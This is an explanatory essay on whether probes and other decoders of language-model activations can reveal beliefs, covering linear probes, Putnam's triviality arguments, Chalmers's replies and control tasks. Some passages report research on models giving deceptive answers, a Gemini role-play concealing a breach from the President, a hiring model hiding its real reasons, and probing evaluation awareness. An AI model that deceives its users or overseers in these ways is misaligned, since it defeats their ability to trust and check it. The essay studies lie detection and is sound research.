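# Can probes show what a neural network believes? Decoding schemes and the triviality problem

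## Probes, decoders and what it means to believe something

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network, without changing the network itself. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes how researchers have used probes to recover grammatical structure, sentiment and factual knowledge from the internals of language models. Since about 2022, several groups have attempted the more ambitious task of predicting whether a statement is true, and some of them describe a successful probe as a way of reading the model's beliefs. That description goes beyond the experimental evidence. How far beyond depends on what a probe measures and what it means to believe something, and neither is obvious.

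### From a sentence to an activation

Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) follow the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" through a language model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a series of layers (LLaMA 30b, the model they studied, has 60). At each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Angels", Trout's baseball team, should get a high probability.

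An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Information moves only forwards through the text, so in "The earth is round" the activation at "The" can't contain anything about roundness, while the activation at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. Truth probes therefore usually read the end of a statement. They also tend to read a fairly late layer, on the guess that a model must work out what a sentence means before its activations can reflect whether the sentence is true.

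### Training a linear probe

Call the activation h. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. Its output is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The term w·h is a weighted sum, the result of multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the products. The sigmoid maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the statement is true.

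To train the probe, researchers collect statements they already know to be true or false. They run each one through the language model, save the activation h, which the probe receives instead of the text, and attach a label y, 1 for true and 0 for false. The weights w start at zero. For each statement, the training procedure adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w and the same multiple of (y − p) to the bias b, where p is the probe's output. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking.

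Suppose each activation vector had two numbers instead of thousands, and training on the first two statements below produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The statements come from a real probing dataset, but the activations are invented.

| Statement | Part in the experiment | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya (true) | training | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Rome is the name of a country (false) | training | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
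| Scandium has the atomic number of 21 (true) | held out | (2, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| The hyena has a freshwater habitat (false) | held out | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |

For Tripoli the sum is 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88. The probe divides the plane with a straight line that has the true statements on one side, and w is perpendicular to that line. When true and false statements separate like this in a real model, w gives a truth direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that such directions can transfer to new datasets far better than wording alone would explain.

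If activations have more numbers than there are training statements, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling, even a random one, so success on the training statements means very little and the probe has to be judged on held-out statements. Azaria and Mitchell, who built the dataset in 2023, held out whole topics. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, and they trained on five and tested on the sixth. (Their probes were small four-layer networks, not linear ones, but the procedure is the same.) When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the experiment on LLaMA 30b, taking the best of ten probes each time, a probe on layer 56 reached 73% accuracy on statements about animals, where guessing would get about half right. Accuracy reached 97% on capital cities, though that topic overlapped heavily with one in the training set.

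### Other decoders, and decoding schemes

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to copy activations through a very wide middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero, so each activation becomes a short list of active units. Researchers then label the units by looking at what switches them on. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a sparse autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, one of which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

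Other decoders produce text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in English and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. An Activation Oracle (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question as input and writes an answer.

Each of these tools sorts the network's states into types, and the tool or its builders assign a content to each type. The sorting and the assignment together make up a decoding scheme. In the worked example, the scheme separates activations with p above 0.5 from the rest and labels one group "true" and the other "false".

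The two parts can vary separately. If we swap all the labels and train again, the probe ends up with w = (−2, 1) and b = 1. The line and the two groups stay the same, but the groups' labels are exchanged, and nothing in the network has changed. If we instead label the statements by whether they concern geography, training will look for a different line through the same points. Without some limit on these choices, an interpreter could find any content in any system. This worry is behind the triviality argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1988, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) revisits for neural networks.

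### Belief as an attitude

Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude to a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing a proposition as, roughly, taking it to be the case. People can also have other attitudes to the same proposition. One person may fear what another hopes for and a third merely supposes for the sake of argument. Chalmers points out that this matters for machines, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is in a very different condition from one that has an earthquake as its goal, even though both involve the same proposition.

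A model can process a sentence without believing it. The false sentence "Rome is the name of a country" affects a model's activations just as a true one would, because the model uses the words to predict what comes next. Finding that content in an activation therefore doesn't show whether the model accepts it.

What a model asserts is also a poor guide to what it believes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) builds on an experiment by Long and colleagues, who instructed models to answer truthfully, deceptively or neutrally and found that linear probes could predict the answer in all three conditions. Such a probe detects what the model is about to say, which is false under the deceptive instruction. A false answer also need not conceal a true belief. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, an example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector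 for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), may have only a reflex.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from an honesty benchmark that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini assured the President that all was well, and added stage directions about the agent's posture and unwavering gaze. Under the benchmark's rules, this is dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation; it seems to have been writing fiction. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed the model's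 belief about what it was, but they infer this from its behaviour, and a sufficiently persistent role-play would look much the same.

A decoder may also pick up a model's representation of someone else's beliefs. Suppose that in a story someone moves Anna's keys from a drawer to a coat while she is out. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to track both where the keys are and where Anna thinks they are, and a decoder could pick up either. The same can happen with ordinary facts. Herrmann and Levinstein note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that test sets have to consist of well-settled claims, and that for such claims "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners".

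### Active and stored beliefs

Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France believes it even while asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, and contrast it with an occurrent belief, which is active at the moment. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks by placing occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, do the same. They add that a model can take in new information from a prompt, so its occurrent representations change during a conversation while the stored ones stay the same.

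A probe reads activations at one layer and one position in one text, so it can find at most an occurrent belief. To show that the model holds the belief dispositionally, researchers would have to show that many different prompts produce the same state. Gemini's readiness to identify as Qwen suggests that they would fail for some beliefs.

### From decodable to believed

Reports of probe results tend to run four claims together. For the statement about scandium they are:

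1. A decoder can recover from the model's activations that the statement is true.
2. The model represents the statement as true.
3. The model uses that representation in producing its output.
4. The model believes that scandium has the atomic number 21.

Held-out accuracy supports the claim about decoding. Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, to explain why it doesn't support a stronger claim. Probes decoded whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe could be just as accurate if the activations preserved only the list of moves and the probe had learned the rules of Othello during its own training. It could then compute the board from the moves, even if the model didn't represent the board anywhere.

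A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it, whereas a model that represents scandium's atomic number could wrongly represent it as 22. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose conditions Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, requires that a pattern in the activations carry the information, that the model use it for its task, and that misrepresentation be possible. On her account, claims 2 and 3 cannot be separated. They are still worth distinguishing, because different experiments provide evidence about use.

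Those experiments are interventions, in which researchers change an activation while the model is running and watch the output. With Othello-GPT, Chalmers reports, they altered the activity that decoded as a black piece on square e4 so that it decoded as a white one, and the model's moves changed to suit a white piece. Truth does not always pass this test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) a linear probe recovered a true-or-false bit perfectly from the activations of a Gemma model, but pushing a reward-trained version along the probe's direction made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers truthful. (A failed push is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the layer or the dose may have been wrong.)

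The fact that a model uses a representation doesn't show that the model believes its content. For example, a model uses its representation of Anna's mistake when it writes that she goes to the drawer. Belief depends on how the content is used. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a believer treats the content as true when reasoning about matters it bears on, and tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the content were true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. They then shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the content as a premise about the world. They concede that nobody has a comprehensive test of this kind, because nobody knows the overall procedure by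 which a model gets from what it represents to what it writes.

### Two theories of belief, and the problem of sincerity

Someone's theory of belief determines how far up the list they need to go. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation with that content that plays the role of a belief. Interpretationists hold that a system's beliefs are those it has under the best overall interpretation of it, and many of them judge an interpretation by how well it predicts behaviour, regardless of the system's internal workings.

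A representationalist can hope that a probe will one day locate a belief, but an interpretationist may not need to look inside the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude, without having read any activations, that "belief" is a useful abstraction for these models.

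The question matters for checking whether a model is sincere. Being insincere means saying what one does not believe, so the check needs some access to the model's beliefs that does not depend on its own statements. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations, and that might rely on race or sex while giving quite different reasons. Researchers already ask decoders about belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gave an Activation Oracle another model's activations and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

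Testing a lie detector requires examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence, because each label is already a claim about what the model believes. When the model has no reason to hide a belief, asking about it in several ways is often enough to identify it. If the model is keeping up a lie, its answers may be part of the lie. Researchers then have to guess at its current belief from what it said and did in other contexts, where it may have believed something else.

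## The argument that an unrestricted decoder can find any belief in any system

An interpreter can choose both how a decoding scheme sorts states and how it assigns contents, and Hilary Putnam built an argument on each choice. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that an interpreter who can sort states at will can describe a rock as running any program. Starting with *Realism and Reason* (1977), he had also argued that even a complete record of which sentences are true does not settle what those sentences are about. He wasn't writing about neural networks, but both arguments have counterparts for probes that take only a few lines of mathematics.

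### A rock that runs every program

Putnam's 1988 argument was against functionalism, a theory of mind he had once defended. Functionalists hold that a state's role, meaning its causes and effects, makes it a belief or a pain, whatever the system is made of. On the computational version, to have a mind is to run the right program.

In the book's appendix, Putnam sets out to prove that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A rock is an open system because light and gravity reach it from outside. A finite automaton is a very simple kind of program, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a table of which state follows which. A physical system realises an automaton (later writers say "implements") if someone can match the system's states to the automaton's states so that the physical changes follow the table.

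Putnam needs two physical principles. According to the Principle of Continuity, electromagnetic and gravitational fields have no sudden jumps, except possibly at a countable number of points. According to the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, an open system is in a different total state at every moment, where a total state is the value of every field at every point inside the system. He thinks the second principle holds for ordinary objects because signals from natural clocks, such as the solar system or decaying atoms, reach all of these objects and leave a slightly different imprint each time, but he doesn't present it as a law of nature.

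His example runs from 12:00 to 12:07, and the automaton alternates between two states, ABABABA. He groups all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute into a collection, s1, and does the same for the other six minutes to get s2 through s7. Since no total state recurs, the collections don't overlap. He then defines state A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and state B as "s2 or s4 or s6".

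| Minute beginning | Rock's total states | Putnam's automaton | A three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | C |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | A |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | C |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | A |

The rock is in A for the first minute, B for the second, and so on, as the automaton's table specifies. If A stands for believing that Tripoli is in Libya and B for not believing it, the rock switches between the two every minute. The last column is an addition to Putnam's example, but his method covers it. The same rock, doing the same things, also runs a machine that cycles through A, B and C.

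Putnam also uses the principle of continuity to argue that A causes B. The clocks outside leave an image on the rock's surface and a matching image just inside it. If we combined the rock's interior at one time with its surface at another, the two images would disagree and the fields would jump along the whole surface, which would violate the principle. Each condition of the surface therefore fits only one of the total states in A. A being who could do any calculation, and who knew that the rock was in A and what its surface was like, could work out the exact total state. Given the laws of physics and the later conditions at the surface, this being could then predict that the rock would go into B.

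Minds have inputs and outputs, and Putnam accepts that an interpreter can't choose those freely, since an object that can't print can't be interpreted as printing. But if an object receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07, the interpreter can still choose what to call the states in between. The object therefore realises any automaton that would turn the first string into the second in that time. Anything that behaves as if it had a certain functional organisation then has it. Putnam concludes that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

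### Searle's wall

John Searle reached a similar result without a proof in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that included the causal relations among program states, could probably rule out his famous wall example. His main objection was that computation isn't a physical feature. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and whether a voltage is a 1 depends on the person treating it that way. Searle concluded that no scientist could discover unknown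 sentences in a person's head, because something is a sentence only for an agent who uses it as one. If he is right, better probes won't help the representationalist.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts Putnam's physics but denies that the rock follows the automaton's table. The entry "A is followed by B" applies whenever the machine might be in A, however it got there, but Putnam's definitions cover only one rock for seven minutes. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a total state on neither list. The all-knowing calculator avoids this problem only because it also has the surface conditions for the following minute, and Chalmers objects that it isn't entitled to them. He adds that a useful automaton also has states that don't come up on a particular run. If the table says that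 C is followed by D but the run never reaches C, nothing in the rock corresponds to C, because Putnam has matched the rock only to that run.

Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could justify rejecting "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as unnatural, so he doesn't raise that objection, though many people do.

He then shows how to save most of the theorem. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as marks on the rock. Write [2, 1] for the clock's second state with the dial at 1. Match [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the states the automaton goes through from its starting state. If state C never appears in that sequence, match it to [1, 2], and match the states after it to [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on. Under this matching, if the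 rock had been in C, it would have gone to D. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each follows a fixed path. Inputs make the path branch, and the clock and dial are then no longer enough, because they behave the same way whatever the input. But an interpreter can still find the automaton in the system if the system also has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The interpreter matches each sequence to the state the automaton would reach after receiving it. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If the first machine has a dial and an input memory, it implements the second. Chalmers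 finds this counterintuitive, but he accepts it for automata of this kind.

He responds by replacing single states with states that have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list [S1, …, Sn], and each part's next value depends on the current values of the parts and the inputs. A system implements the automaton only if each part has its own physical region and the rules hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. The interpreter must therefore label the settings of each part rather than each whole state. A system with 20 parts and two physical settings per part has about a million whole states, but only 40 settings to label.

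The interpreter could still label at will if every part kept a complete record of all the parts and inputs at the previous step. But with three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No physical system can grow like that. Chalmers would still like his definition to exclude this case, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

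The demand for separate regions is hard to apply to neural networks, because two linear probes for quite different contents may draw on the same units. Chalmers suspected that the demand was too strict even for ordinary computers, which can move an item from one place in memory to another while a program runs. He also showed that without some requirement that the parts be independent, dividing a system into parts does not rule out trivial implementations.

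Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a finite stretch of time every open system still implements the trace of an automaton's run. This reply has some force for conscious experience, since it is odd to think that an idle part of the brain could affect what someone feels now merely by being ready to act. It has much less force for belief, because unused dispositions are a large part of what a belief is. Even on a sunny day, someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry is disposed to take one if it rains.

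Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that the repaired theories are still compatible with a weaker version of the universal result. Chalmers allows that one machine could implement two automata that are each sufficient for a mind, in which case he would count two minds. In a related reply to Searle, he says that an observer can choose which of a system's computational descriptions to use, but whether the system fits a given description is objective. That seems right about the wall, but it doesn't refute Searle's point that physics doesn't determine which description the observer should choose.

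### Permuting what the words refer to

Suppose we have a perfect record of which sentences a system holds true. Putnam asked in 1977 whether even an ideal theory, consistent and right about every observation, would determine what its words refer to. Because such a theory is consistent, it has a model, which is a collection of objects arranged so that all the theory's sentences come out true. We can choose a model with as many objects as the world has and pair its objects one-to-one with things in the world in any way we like. Under any such pairing, the words refer to things in the world and the theory is true of them.

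The version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) is simpler. It starts with an interpretation that gives each predicate an extension (the set of things it applies to) in every possible world. Putnam proves that if at least one predicate applies to some things and not others in at least one world, then a different interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true in every possible world.

The new interpretation comes from a permutation P, which reshuffles the objects in a world so that each takes the place of exactly one object, possibly itself. A name that referred to a now refers to P(a), the object that takes a's place. A predicate that had the extension R now has the extension P(R), the set of objects that take the places of R's members. Since a is in R exactly when P(a) is in P(R), simple sentences keep their truth values, and so do sentences built from them with "not", "and" and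 "some".

Three objects are enough to show this. The permutation could replace Tripoli with Rome, Rome with Libya, and Libya with Tripoli.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tripoli" | Tripoli | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Libya |
| "Libya" | Libya | Tripoli |
| "is a city" | Tripoli, Rome | Rome, Libya |
| "is in" | the pair Tripoli, Libya | the pair Rome, Tripoli |

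"Tripoli is a city" is true under both the usual interpretation and the permuted one. Under the permuted one, "Tripoli" refers to Rome, and "is a city" still applies to Rome. "Libya is a city" is false under both. "Tripoli is in Libya" is true under both, because the permuted "is in" stands for a relation that holds only between Rome and Tripoli. This relation is peculiar, but it is consistent with the list of true and false sentences. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, which gives six interpretations under which every sentence in this language has the same truth value. In Putnam's own example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in worlds that contain both a cat on some mat and a cherry on some tree. With suitable adjustments in other worlds, "A cat is on a mat" stays true in just the same worlds.

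Putnam denies that causes settle what a word refers to, though that is most people's first thought, because our use of "Tripoli" goes back to Tripoli and not to Rome. He argues that how the word "causes" refers is just as puzzling. In *Models and Reality* (1980), he says the same of talk about what would have happened. We can reinterpret such talk along with everything else, so it can't rule out an unwanted interpretation until something has fixed its own meaning.

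This is the weakest step in the argument. A causal theorist thinks that causation itself fixes reference, whether or not anyone has interpreted the word "causes". A fingerprint on a glass is Smith's because Smith touched the glass, even if nobody has a word for touching. David Lewis proposed a different restriction, which *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) describes as a division of classes into natural and arbitrary ones.

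Truth probes are especially vulnerable to the permutation argument because they only label each sentence true or false, and a permutation preserves those labels. When a probe labels "Tripoli is in Libya" as true, researchers take the subject matter from the English sentence they gave the model. The permutation argument casts doubt on the inference from "the model marks this sentence as true" to "the model has a belief about Tripoli", but it gives no reason to distrust the label itself.

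### Enough dimensions will fit any labelling

Putnam drew up his lists of states after watching the rock. Someone who fits a probe and never tests it on new statements is in much the same position, and in 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how easy the fitting is. Take N points in a space of d dimensions, in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. There are 2^N ways to label the points true or false. A flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in general) can separate the true points from the false ones for this many of the labellings:

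$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For three points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a line cannot separate are those that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. Whenever N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so the total is exactly 2^N.

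A linear probe fits the labels exactly if its weighted sum w·h + b is 1 on every statement labelled true and −1 on every statement labelled false. For N statements, this gives N equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the offset. If the points are in general position and N ≤ d + 1, a solution always exists.

Fitting a linear probe to 1,000 statements, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers, means solving 1,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns. So a perfect probe exists for each of the 2^1000 possible labellings, whether the labels are truth values or the results of coin flips. Even at 8,194 statements, twice the number of unknowns, a linear probe can fit exactly half of all possible labellings. Azaria and Mitchell's whole dataset is well below that size, with 6,084 statements.

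None of this depends on what the network has learned. The same count would apply if we replaced each activation with a vector of random numbers. The resulting decoding is trivial in the sense that it would succeed for any network, because the person who chose the labels supplied the content.

Testing a probe on held-out statements can show whether it has merely fitted arbitrary labels. If the labels are coin flips, the training set contains no information about the labels of new statements, so the probe will get about half of them right. On 200 new statements, it would score between 43% and 57% about 95 times in 100. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe scored 73% on a topic missing from its training data, which is far outside that range, so the number of dimensions can't explain the result.

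Testing a probe on new statements is roughly like Chalmers's counterfactual requirement for the rock. Both require a decoding scheme to work for states that its maker didn't use to build it. But Chalmers's condition concerns what the system would do next, while a held-out test checks only whether the decoder's output matches the label.

Any label that follows a rule can pass such a test, including "concerns geography". The test also can't distinguish between two rules that agree on every statement in the dataset, as "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" do for well-settled claims. Such rivals are easy to construct, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman used them to raise a general problem about induction. Suppose we call a statement "datatrue" if it is true and in the researchers' dataset, or false and outside it. On that dataset, a probe detects datatruth exactly as accurately as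 it detects truth. Adding more statements to the dataset doesn't help, because the definition then covers them too. We are surely right to prefer truth, but the probe's accuracy doesn't justify that preference.

### A layer that loses nothing

Held-out testing is no defence at all against a decoder that is powerful enough. Suppose that two different inputs never produce the same activation at some layer. The layer is then lossless, in the sense that its activation determines the input. Write f for the function from inputs to activations, so that h = f(x), and let g be any property of the input. Define the decoder

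$$D(h) = g\big(f^{-1}(h)\big)$$

This decoder recovers the input from the activation and then computes the property from that input. Its output D(f(x)) equals the property g(x) for every input x, so it is also correct on held-out statements.

In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to probing. A layer computes its activations from the text, so it can't carry more information about a property than the text does, and a lossless layer carries exactly as much. In that sense, every lossless layer of every network contains the same information about truth as the text. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it gives different inputs different activations.

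The four statements in the worked example of a linear probe had the activations (2, 1), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2). All four differ, so a decoder can use the activations to identify each statement, then look it up in an encyclopaedia to see whether it is true. The decoder will be right every time, but the knowledge that Tripoli is in Libya is in the encyclopaedia. If we swap in an encyclopaedia that puts Tripoli in Tunisia, the decoder will report that instead, although the activations haven't changed. Goldstein and Levinstein's example of a probe that contains the rules of Othello is a decoder of this sort.

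Real layers may not be perfectly lossless, because the activation at one word contains no information about later words and computers round numbers off. But a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, while a sentence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs only about 150. The vector therefore has enough capacity for every such sentence to have its own activation, though this doesn't guarantee that each one does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues treat losslessness as a fairly weak assumption and use it to prove that an unrestricted alignment map, which translates activations into the variables of an algorithm, can match any network to any algorithm.

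A lossless layer is what Chalmers called an input memory. He could find a prime tester inside a machine that prints zeros for the same reason that the encyclopaedia decoder works. If a system keeps a full record of its inputs, an interpreter can read into it anything computable from those inputs. Chalmers avoided this problem by looking at how the parts of a system act on one another, which a probe that reads one layer at one position doesn't measure. Researchers more often respond by limiting the decoder's complexity, since D may have to undo everything the network did to the text and also contain a great many facts.

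### From decoding to belief

To draw a conclusion about belief from any of this, the sceptic has to add the premise that a system believes whatever some scheme can decode from it. The sceptic assumes this premise only to show that it leads to absurdity.

Suppose a model reads "The earth is flat" and one of its layers preserves the whole sentence. A decoder that contains a geography textbook can take that layer as input and output "false", while one that contains a flat-earth pamphlet can output "true". Each decoder's output matches its own source on every input. If decoding were enough for belief, the model would believe both that the earth is flat and that it isn't. So would the retina of someone reading the sentence, since the pattern of light on it also determines the words. But the example doesn't show that the model has no view of the earth's shape, because the same two decoders would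 work on a model that firmly believed the earth is round.

Putnam's theorem about automata is a problem for the view that running the right program is enough for having beliefs. Defenders of that view can adopt Chalmers's repair and say that the rock has no beliefs because it lacks the right dispositions, but they then need a principled account of which ways of dividing a system into parts count. That account would also affect claims about what the system's states represent. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out, what an internal state represents depends partly on which algorithm the system runs, so lax rules for matching systems to algorithms may allow too many claims about representation.

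Searle's argument is compatible with people having beliefs, because he holds that minds have their contents intrinsically. He denies only that computation over sentences in the head could give them those contents. The permutation argument, by contrast, applies to a person's sentences exactly as it does to a model's. Putnam responded by giving up the picture of reference as a relation between words and a world that is independent of every description of it, rather than concluding that people fail to refer to anything. Anyone who wants to use the argument against language models alone has to say what connects a person's word "Tripoli" to the city and is missing in the model's case. Causal contact is the obvious candidate, but many people with beliefs about Tripoli know of it only from what others have said or written.

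## The view that a simple decoder that generalises is enough

Researchers who train probes usually answer the triviality argument by restricting the decoder. They hold that a decoding scheme is informative about the network if the decoder is simple, which in practice nearly always means linear, and works on examples not used to build it.

There is a good reason to allow only linear decoders. Each unit in a network's next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the activations it receives, and a linear probe does little more than this. So if a probe can separate true statements from false ones, a unit in the next layer could do so too, using the same weights.

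A linear probe is also too simple to store a large body of facts. Suppose we give one only the words of a statement, so that it has one score for each word and outputs "true" when the total is above zero. "Tripoli is in Libya" and "Rome is in Italy" need totals above zero, while "Tripoli is in Italy" and "Rome is in Libya" need totals of zero or below. But the two true statements together contain the same words as the two false ones, so both pairs have the same combined total, and no choice of scores can get all four right. If a linear probe on a network's activations does get all four right, the network must already have combined the city with the country.

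### When the translation does all the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a general version of this reasoning in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He criticises an argument similar to those about Putnam's rock and Searle's wall, but about a waterfall. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a different final state. We can number some of the initial states and choose any rearrangement of the numbers. If the rearrangement sends 1 to 3, we label the final state that follows initial state 1 "3", and we label the others in the same way. Under these labels, the waterfall computes the rearrangement, which might represent the moves of a chess program.

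Aaronson considers someone trying to play chess using a waterfall. The player would need one method for turning a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall and another for reading a good move off the final state. For a new position, no one has yet matched the final state to a move, and doing so requires working out a good move first. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it and needs similar time and memory.

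Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. A problem is among the hardest if every other problem in P can be translated into it. But if the translator may itself use polynomial time, it can solve the original problem without using the target problem, and every problem in P then counts as hardest. So theorists usually limit the translator to a very small working memory. Aaronson applies this idea to philosophy of mind, arguing that a claim that a waterfall and a chess program do equivalent things has content only if the translation between them is too weak to do either job by itself.

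For probes, this means asking whether the decoder could tell true statements from false ones without the network. The encyclopaedia decoder could, since it uses the activation only to identify the input sentence, but a linear probe on the four statements about Tripoli and Rome couldn't.

Aaronson also discusses a theorem from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, which relates simplicity to success on new examples. Suppose a learner considers a finite list H of possible rules, one of which is correct. The learner draws m examples at random and picks any rule that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new examples from the same source, provided that

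$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

A short list of rules makes it unlikely that a bad rule will fit the examples by luck. If any rule on the list can be written in 100 bits, there are at most 2^100 rules, and 739 examples are enough to guarantee 90% accuracy with 99% confidence.

By this standard, however, a linear probe is not simple. With 4,096 weights and an offset at 16 bits each, it takes 65,552 bits to write down, and the same guarantee would require about 454,000 statements. Truth-probing datasets are far smaller. A linear probe may still generalise from far fewer statements, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so nearly all the evidence that it does has to come from the held-out test.

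### Control tasks

A probe with hidden layers can learn far more than a linear one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to measure how much of a probe's success comes from this capacity. The probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang then built a second task from the same sentences. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a part of speech, which was its correct label wherever it occurred. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", that was its correct label in both the training and test sentences. No fact about English connects a word to its label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control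 task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so most of what the layer added was the ability to memorise. Cutting it to 10 units removed much of that ability and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

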